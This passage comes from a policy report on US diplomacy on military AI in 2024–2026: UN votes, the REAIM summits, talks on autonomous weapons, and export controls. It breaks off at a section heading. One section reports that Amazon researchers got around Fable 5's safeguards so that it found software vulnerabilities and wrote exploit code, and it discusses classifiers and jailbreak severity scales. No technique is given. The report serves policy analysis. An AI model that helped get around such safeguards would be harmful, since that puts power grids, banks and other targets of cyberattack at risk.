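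Depp supported the declaration but did not think that such exchanges were enough. He thought that a text signed only by countries that already agree with it "is simply writing down an existing norm", and that it would constrain governments only if it drew in undecided ones. The jump in endorsements suggests that the State Department could draw them in to some extent. It is much harder to say whether the new endorsers changed what their armies did. The first plenary took place only ten months before the administration changed, and a defence ministry can take longer than that to rewrite its testing rules.

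### How the work stopped

The best published account of why US work on the declaration ended is still one sentence in a February 2026 Just Security article, which links the end to the 2025 change of administration. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) said that the United States "has suspended its efforts", although the declaration had gained considerable support among like-minded states. Neither article gives a month or cites an official announcement, and "suspended" leaves open whether the work could resume.

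The State Department had planned to bring the endorsers together every year, so a second plenary would have been due around March 2025, but there is no sign that it took place. Most likely, new officials let the work lapse and saw no need to announce it. They could do this easily because the declaration is voluntary, with no treaty body to notify and no procedure for withdrawal. Just Security's dating also suggests that the work stopped before the export order of July 2025, but it is too vague to be certain.

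No official statement has come to light on whether the United States still endorses the Political Declaration. The closest is the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), a speech that American diplomats prepared for a UN disarmament committee. In October 2025 they claimed that the country continued "to set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". They cited President Trump's AI Action Plan in support and did not mention the declaration, which would have been the obvious evidence to offer if the administration still valued it.

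The speech also rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. That objection cannot fully explain why the work stopped, because the United States wrote the declaration and ran the process outside the UN, and no international body had authority over the endorsers. An administration that objected only to global governance could have kept the declaration as an American-led alternative. The administration may have disliked the text for other reasons, such as its origin under President Biden or its lack of enforcement, but officials have not said so.

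The July 2025 reorganisation then removed the bureau that had been responsible for the declaration. The new Bureau of Emerging Threats deals with adversaries' use of technology, whereas the declaration set out how its endorsers should behave. DiNanno did not mention the declaration in his March 2026 testimony.

American forces could still follow the ten measures without any diplomacy, because the measures began as Pentagon policy. But the Pentagon's direction had changed by then. Its AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", according to Just Security. The strategy limits AI only to "any lawful use". The declaration's measures went further, since an army can break no law and still field a system that it has tested poorly or that its operators do not understand. The strategy does not repudiate the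 declaration, and older Pentagon rules may still require much of the same care. But the strategy suggests that promises to 53 other governments had little influence on its drafting.

The other endorsers could have continued without the United States. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal were already chairing working groups, and their commitments did not lapse when the Americans stopped organising meetings. But no later meeting is known. Four smaller countries would find it hard to replace the United States, which had supplied most of the diplomatic effort and much of the technical experience. Horowitz and Kahn suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of the training and advice that the declaration's members used to share.

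## American votes and refusals at the UN and the military AI summits

The UN publishes vote tallies, so American votes there are easier to date than the end of American work on the Political Declaration. The United States also often explains its votes.

Most of these votes begin in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly. The committee votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them a few weeks later. Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, but a government that votes for one endorses a principle or helps to start a process.

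### Support in 2024

In 2024, the Biden administration's last full year, the United States backed international texts on military AI inside and outside the UN. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, it was one of about 60 countries that endorsed a "blueprint for action". According to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*, the blueprint covered risk assessments, human control and ways to build confidence between rivals. It also affirmed the importance of human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. About 30 governments, including China's, attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

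The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM summits, then took a resolution on military AI to the UN's First Committee. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The United States voted in favour (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

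The 2024 resolution made few demands. Governments agreed to address risks such as an arms race or a miscalculation in a crisis, and to voluntarily share knowledge with developing countries. They also asked the UN Secretary-General to collect their views in a report. The report was to focus on uses of military AI other than autonomous weapons, which governments were already discussing separately.

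### Opposition in 2025

A year later the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a successor. Its main practical step was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, where governments would discuss the Secretary-General's report and what to do next. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). This time the United States voted against, together with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi.

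The new text asked for only slightly more than the old one, adding a meeting to the report. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on many of the resolution's paragraphs, and in the Assembly none drew more than four votes against. At least one of the five countries that voted against the whole resolution therefore did not vote against its most disputed paragraph, though the tallies do not show which.

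The Assembly also adopted its first resolution on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The majority demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons no longer exist. The United States voted against this resolution too, but so did France and Britain.

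The nuclear vote is weaker evidence of a change in American policy. The Biden administration had no earlier resolution on the subject to vote on, and Britain and France also voted against this one, which suggests that another American president might have done the same. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Six of the nine voted against it, so the other three, China, India and Pakistan, must have abstained.

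The three Western nuclear powers accepted the principle of human control, which they had already promised in their joint statement. But the majority demanded it across the whole command network and tied that demand to abolishing nuclear weapons. Despite opposing the nuclear resolution, France and Britain endorsed the REAIM text, a set of voluntary principles for military AI in general, in A Coruña two months later.

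### The reasons American diplomats gave

On 27 October 2025, before the votes, the American delegation told the First Committee that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive" and conflicted with the president's policy. The delegation said that AI governance had to respect national sovereignty, and offered to work with other countries "to foster innovation while resisting unnecessary restrictions". It also said that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements, presumably by making violations easier to detect.

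After the committee voted on 6 November, the US delegation explained its opposition to the military AI resolution in its *Explanation of vote*. It objected mainly that the resolution risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with centralised control over the technology and over American "warfighters". It said that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty and "stifle innovation". The delegation added that the American armed forces had been the first to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI.

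This worry about where a UN process may lead has some basis, because the Assembly's requests on autonomous weapons have grown. In 2023 the First Committee asked the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023). Two years later the Assembly urged governments to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 a large majority called for those negotiations. A government that never wants a treaty on military AI therefore has a reason to object when the Assembly first asks for a report.

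The reason is not strong, because no Assembly majority could have bound the United States to a treaty, and its diplomats could have argued for voluntary measures at the Geneva meeting. Russia had also voted against the resolution, but it attended the meeting and argued against binding rules there.

Neither American statement mentions exports, foreign sales or the American AI Exports Program. The October statement cites the AI Action Plan, but for its policy of bringing AI into the American armed forces. The concern for innovation is the closest either statement comes to a commercial reason. Innovation could include the interests of companies that sell abroad, but the delegation used the word in connection with development and unnecessary restrictions in general.

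Exports may have influenced the vote even though they went unmentioned, since a delegation that wanted to protect American sales would be unlikely to say so in a disarmament committee. Klare connects the vote to President Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI, and to claims by technology executives that even mild international controls threaten their work on advanced models. Both explanations involve the interests of American companies, but they concern what the companies may build rather than where they sell it.

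Votes unrelated to AI are better evidence. In 2024 the First Committee approved a resolution on environmental norms in arms control agreements without a vote. In 2025 the United States asked for a vote on a text on the same subject, which the Assembly adopted by 178 to 1. The United States also asked for a vote on confidence-building measures in Central Africa, which passed by 171 to 1. In its explanation of vote, the delegation complained about references to gender and the UN's development goals in a report on cyber security.

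The administration had become more hostile to UN disarmament texts in general, which AI export promotion cannot explain. A resolution on military AI would probably have met some of that hostility even if no American company sold AI abroad. This supports the common-cause explanation, but leaves open whether the prospect of sales hardened the American position on AI in particular.

### Engagement outside the UN

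In its explanation of vote, the United States also said that it welcomed engagement on military AI with other nations "outside the UN". It had such an opportunity within three months, at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Middle powers organise the REAIM summits outside the UN, and the United States had endorsed the texts of the first two.

Besides the principles on human oversight and chains of command, endorsers of the A Coruña text, "Pathways to Action", committed to risk assessments, robust testing, and training for military AI operators. They also agreed to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", as Waldersee reported. Pentagon policies already required much of this.

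The United States refused the text even though it was weaker on nuclear weapons than the Seoul blueprint, which the United States had endorsed 17 months earlier. According to RSIS, the text omitted human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the United States had accepted in Seoul. It also left out an expert commission's proposals for a central network of experts and a permanent dialogue between governments. Other parts of the text were more specific than the blueprint. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies.

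Support for the text grew slowly after the summit. On 5 February, 35 governments endorsed it. RSIS reported 40 endorsements by 26 February, and a later version of the Spanish foreign ministry's page, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), lists 45, still well below the total of about 60 in Seoul. None of the three counts includes the United States.

China had endorsed the first summit's text in 2023 but not the Seoul blueprint, so the A Coruña text was the first from a REAIM summit that neither China nor the United States supported. The American refusal may have discouraged others. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Rivalry also mattered. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them when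 their adversaries may not.

Five of the seven governments that signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025 endorsed the A Coruña text: Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The United States and Israel did not. Joining an American-led commercial coalition evidently does not prevent a government from accepting principles on military AI. The comparison is weaker evidence about the United States itself, which has more companies to promote and a larger military AI programme than the other members.

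The list also includes Norway and the Philippines, neither of which had endorsed the American-led declaration by March 2024. Their support suggests that some countries close to the United States still wanted voluntary rules. American diplomats could have tried to lead these countries without conceding any authority to the UN.

As with the Political Declaration, an objection to "global governance" cannot fully explain the refusal in Spain. The administration may have wanted a different kind of engagement, such as direct talks with a single government, and it later agreed to a channel with China. But there is no record since 2025 of the United States joining a large group of countries in endorsing shared principles for military AI, inside or outside the UN.

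### The scientific panel and the Geneva meeting

On 12 February, a week after A Coruña, the General Assembly approved the members of an international scientific panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms and assess the technology's effects and risks, but they have no power to regulate it. The vote was 117 to 2, AP reported, with the United States and Paraguay against and American allies in Europe and Asia in favour.

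Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the American mission, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection of its experts as opaque. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts.

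Lovelace came closer to stating the administration's commercial aims than the delegates in the First Committee had. She said that the United States would do all it could to accelerate innovation and build AI infrastructure, and would support "like-minded nations working together to encourage the development of AI". She did not mention exports, but the administration's alternative to a UN process, as she described it, resembles Pax Silica, the coalition through which the administration promotes sales.

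The military AI meeting that the United States had voted against took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that it was the first meeting on the subject under UN auspices and that the United States did not attend. The participants discussed the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help find targets in Iran earlier that year. No American official was there to explain how people had checked the system's suggestions.

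Attending the consultations would not have committed the United States to anything. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, though most thought further consultations would be useful.

The administration probably stayed away because it did not want to lend weight to a process it had opposed. A shortage of diplomats is unlikely to explain the absence, since American officials took part in talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva later that year. Senior officials may have been busy preparing for the second Pax Silica summit, which the State Department held the following week, but a meeting like the one in Geneva does not need an under secretary.

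### The Security Council debate

France convened a Security Council debate on AI on 23 September 2026. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the message to the Council. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

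Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and to limit international cooperation to sharing good practice. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he accepted international dialogue but warned that it must not "drift towards global governance". American diplomats had made the same objection to the 2025 resolution, and the administration has not said in either case how far dialogue can go before it counts as governance.

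At least two leading American AI companies asked governments for some of the controls that the administration rejected. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for international cooperation. Klare's explanation that the 2025 vote reflected technology executives' fear of controls fits poorly with these later requests.

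Britain, a close ally, disagreed with the United States at the UN but still worked with it on AI safety. In the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband called for rigorous testing of the most advanced models and a single set of global principles and standards. He also said that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests such models, was working "hand in glove" with the United States. This technical cooperation fits Kratsios's preference for shared expertise and needs no UN mandate.

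In the debate, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to countries that form an "us-versus-them clique in the tech sector" and press others to use their technology instead of China's, an apparent reference to the United States. A Chinese official would see Pax Silica as such a clique. Fu's complaint is self-interested, because Chinese companies compete for the same customers, but it shows how export promotion could weaken US credibility. If Washington later proposed limits on AI, Beijing could portray them as another way to win the market.

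Other governments show little sign of having accepted this view. Many of those that opposed the United States in UN votes had joined Pax Silica or signed the Declaration on AI Opportunity. They seem to treat American technology and American positions on arms control as separate.

### The autumn 2026 First Committee

When the First Committee discussed military AI again in October 2026, the United States maintained that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. No vote count for a new resolution on military AI has been found, so the 2025 vote is the latest firm evidence of how the United States votes on the subject. Supporters of common rules plan to meet again at a REAIM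 summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

On 29 October the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. The United States had also opposed the 2025 resolution on these weapons.

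In November, another committee approved a separate Russian resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57. The resolution explicitly excludes military use. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), Western governments particularly resisted its passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. Such passages affect AI vendors much more directly than a discussion of targeting software does, and the United States was far from alone in opposing them.

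### An older refusal on autonomous weapons

The United States was already resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons before the Trump administration returned. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In December 2021, most governments at the convention's review conference wanted to negotiate binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The Biden administration instead proposed spending two years on a voluntary "code of conduct", but the proposal got little support. The conference agreed only to ten days of further talks in 2022.

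The Biden administration opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons while promoting voluntary ones, first with the code of conduct and later with the Political Declaration. The Trump administration continued to oppose binding limits. Its larger break with Biden's policy was to withdraw support from the voluntary texts on military AI more broadly.

The United States did not go quite so far on autonomous weapons. In early October 2026 it proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted binding rules within one year. The American proposal resembles Biden's code of conduct, but with a longer timetable.

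It is also hard to reconcile with DiNanno's demand for enforceable agreements. Either the administration applies his standard selectively, or it offered the instrument mainly to prevent a treaty. Campaigners had already accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken a text affirming the need for human control over weapons, which government experts adopted in Geneva in September, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026).

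The experts' text was meant to prepare for the convention's next review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urged governments to base a new protocol on the experts' work, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations.

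After a night of bargaining, the parties agreed on 21 November to a weaker plan. A group of government experts will develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties chose a milder verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing Swiss radio and television, that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

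Campaigners blamed Russia more than the United States for the obstruction, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections about procedure had also forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings. Even if the American delegation had been more cooperative, the talks might not have produced a treaty mandate, because Russia could have blocked one alone.

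The result differs from the American proposal of October in that the process will last two years instead of five and the parties did not rule out a binding protocol. The United States could have blocked this plan under the consensus rule but did not. Its diplomats in Geneva were more flexible than its delegation in New York had suggested when it promised to reject "any and all" UN efforts to control AI. They may have been more flexible partly because the United States can still use the consensus rule to refuse a binding protocol if the experts recommend one in 2028.

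Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the plan a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the parties had not begun negotiations at once. Both reactions are reasonable. The plan gives governments a deadline and a text to work on, but it follows more than a decade of discussions about these weapons, which armies are starting to use.

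Treaty supporters can also avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the convention. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that governments banned antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions this way. The United States could not block an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated outside the convention, but it could decline to join, as it has with the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Russia, Israel and probably China would likely do the same.

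## Export controls that cut across the sales message

While American diplomats resisted international limits on AI, the administration restricted which foreigners could have the technology. Most of these restrictions are export controls on chips, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed an export control on two finished AI models. Less than two weeks later, partners came to Washington for the State Department's second Pax Silica summit to hear about access to American AI. The United States had just withdrawn some of that access without notice.

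### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations in the company's Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

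Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without an individual licence. The requirement applied "until further notice", and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but Americans could still use both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

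Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. He did not explain what they might do with them. An administration official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got around the safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

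The other company was Amazon. Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. It also said that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter to the administration.

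Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist, iTnews reported. This dispute does not by itself explain the order, because Amazon's findings gave officials a separate reason to act. But it made it harder for foreign customers to judge whether they had lost access because of a security problem or because of the dispute.

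The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The provision that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet his order applied to every foreigner, British as well as Chinese. Users of a cloud service also receive only the model's answers, not the model. Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June argued that access to a model also falls outside them.

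### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic describes the approved organisations as American, so its foreign partners had to wait longer.

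On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still consulting the government about giving Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and devote staff and computing power to joint research. These promises are closer to safety regulation than the export order was, because they limit what an American company does at home. In its *Statement on the US government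 directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process.

The State Department does not appear to have taken part in the decision. Commerce sent the letters, and when Anthropic listed the agencies it had worked with on frontier AI security that spring, it named Commerce, the Treasury and two White House offices, but not State. Jacob Helberg, who was responsible for the summit, still had to explain the order to the countries he was courting.

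### India's request for assured access

India had particular reason to ask. In early June, Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing to Indian organisations, giving them an older model, Mythos Preview, for cybersecurity testing. The order followed within days, according to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's ministry of electronics and information technology, raised the matter with Helberg on 24 June.

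Krishnan said that India could not accept "abrupt cutoffs" in a technology it was expected to use. In Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026), he said the Americans would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". He reported a stronger American assurance to Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off".

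Helberg did not repeat either version in public. He called the talks "very sensitive national security discussions" and promised a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. Krishnan himself said India would have to wait and see how the assurance worked in practice. The assurance was weak because it was apparently unwritten and came from a department that does not control export licences. Two days later, Lutnick reserved the right to change who had access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, Indian government sources said the United States still wanted some restrictions in place before wide distribution, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

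Taken literally, the stronger version would make it very hard to recall a dangerous model. Suppose researchers discover, a month after a model's release, that a simple prompt gets it to plan attacks on power grids. Washington would have to break its promise to India or leave the model online while the developer looked for a fix. Indian ministries that had built public services on the model would press to keep it online, and so might American officials trying to sell to them.

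The assurance also gives Washington a reason to do more checking before release. Krishnan said the Americans were considering an internal review for this purpose. Safety advocates would generally prefer a careful review to a sudden recall, but a review cannot find everything. Anthropic says that it, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers still found a way around one of those safeguards.

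A more workable promise would therefore allow emergency withdrawals, and set out how serious a flaw must be, how much notice partners would get and what they could use in the meantime. State could negotiate these terms with partners. Anthropic and several other companies are already drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. An older model already answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so it could serve as a substitute.

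### Nvidia chips for China

In December 2025, six months before the Anthropic order, Helberg defended a looser policy towards China, telling reporters that the administration was right to approve some sales of Nvidia's AI chips there. He said that winning the AI race required "the best innovation and the most diffusion" and that the administration had "struck the right balance", Kyiv Post reported.

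Commerce put the decision into a rule the following month. It had previously presumed it would refuse licences to send such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's performance is below a limit that Nvidia's H200 falls under, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). The State Department defended the policy and joined the review of individual licences.

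The rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations in most countries outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

### The November rule on data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced AI chips had found that they could rent access to them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop this.

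Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters must also find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to name them, the Commerce Department presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

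BIS issued the rule but said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. BIS did not name State as an author. The interagency licence review may still give State a say in how Commerce applies the rule to particular buyers.

Some of those buyers are in Pax Silica countries. In December 2025, Helberg had cited Singapore as a partner with both industrial capacity and strategic alignment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that, eleven months later, Lutnick judged that Singapore and four other countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party to the transaction has prior approval. Israeli chip designers cannot obtain the "authorized" status open to designers in Taiwan and many allied countries.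 Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that Commerce has not already approved. Singapore, the UAE and Israel had all signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology the day before BIS released the rule.

Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new licence requirement in Singapore and the other four countries if they report monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a local competitor. The exemption has a security rationale, because Washington can supervise American companies more closely, but it also favours American sellers of computing power.

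### Whether controls hurt or help sales

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, several former American officials warned that erratic controls were undermining the export campaign. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary on emerging technologies, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Once a buyer is running such a model on its own machines, no foreign government can switch it off. Daniel Remler, a former technology adviser at State, said the AI industry was "frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy.

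Price also makes Chinese AI attractive. Emily Weinstein, formerly of the Commerce Department, said China could offer models, and often the infrastructure they run on, free or at much lower cost. She compared this to the spread of the telecoms company Huawei. A poorer country that builds on cheap Chinese systems may later find them incompatible with American ones.

The diplomatic response was milder than these predictions. Thirty-five countries endorsed the Declaration on AI Opportunity while Commerce still barred foreigners from Fable 5. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean for the spread of American technology. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, criticised the restrictions as excessively nationalist, according to ABP Live's *America’s AI Kill Switch And The Quest For Digital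 Sovereignty*, and the European Union stressed its need for digital sovereignty. Buyers can also use American models for the hardest tasks and keep an open model in reserve, which would cost American companies some sales but not the whole market.

The State Department responded that controls and exports support each other. Asked about the Anthropic order, a representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding. If criminals could freely use a model that is very good at cyberattacks, they could attack the partners' own power grids and banks. Controls may also make sales politically possible in Washington. The security conditions in the exports program and the Qatar agreement let officials approve large deals they might otherwise have refused.

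The November rule fits this argument better than the June order. Exporters can read the rule, calculate whether a data centre exceeds the threshold and comment until January 2027. Operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. But BIS claims that its 2023 rules already restricted some of these rental arrangements, a claim that surprised many companies. The June order gave customers no notice, criteria or exemption for allies. It also took a defensive tool from the partners that Helberg said a careful release would protect.

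Unpredictable controls therefore seem more damaging to sales than strict ones, and controls on models may stay unpredictable. Commerce had never enforced the Biden-era control on the trained parameters of advanced models, and the November rule formally removed it. Foreign buyers now have no published rule from which to learn which models the United States might withhold, so the next restriction could again come in a private letter. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that a legal system for controlling things can govern capabilities that people use over the internet.

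### Denial and mutual limits

These measures all deny technology to others without limiting the United States, as export controls generally do, so they don't show that the administration is willing to restrain AI itself. Safety advocates who look to arms control want mutual limits that also bind the United States, because a dangerous system built in California concerns them as much as one built in Beijing.

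None of the three measures required the United States to give anything up. The June order left Anthropic free to train a more powerful model the next day. Ordinary Americans lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. The January rule protects American customers' place in the queue for chips. The November rule restricts how much computing power a Chinese company, but not an American one, can rent. BIS said openly that it wanted to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models.

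The administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic was more directly about a limit on American military AI. Anthropic told the armed forces that they could not use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by blacklisting the company. Because the administration rejected this limit from an American supplier, it is unlikely to seek a similar one from China.

Denying exports can still make the world safer. Fewer countries and companies would have the most dangerous systems, and a country with a large lead can spend longer on testing. But the lead helps safety only if the country uses it to be cautious, and the Trump administration mostly presents its lead as a means to dominance. Denying exports also gives China a reason to build up its own chip industry, which would eventually make American controls less effective.

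The November rule might still help arms control negotiators. A treaty on training large models would need a unit for measuring computing power and records of who uses that power. Commerce has defined such a unit and told exporters to collect information about data centres' customers. A treaty would also have to apply the same checks to data centres in the United States and give Chinese inspectors some way to confirm the results.

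Washington could also offer access to chips in negotiations, relaxing its controls in return for verifiable limits on Chinese AI and accepting equivalent limits itself. The administration does not appear to have asked Beijing for any limit on AI in return for reopening the Chinese market to the H200.

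## The US–China AI dialogue and the proposal to verify the bioweapons ban with AI

In September 2026, the Trump administration agreed with Beijing to hold talks on AI risks and open a channel for AI incidents, even as its export controls kept the best American chips from Chinese companies. A year earlier, President Trump had proposed using AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. These two initiatives are the best evidence that some diplomacy aimed at restraint survived the change of administration. But the State Department's arms control officials have no visible role in the initiative with Beijing, and the verification proposal would limit biological weapons, not AI.

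### What Washington and Beijing agreed

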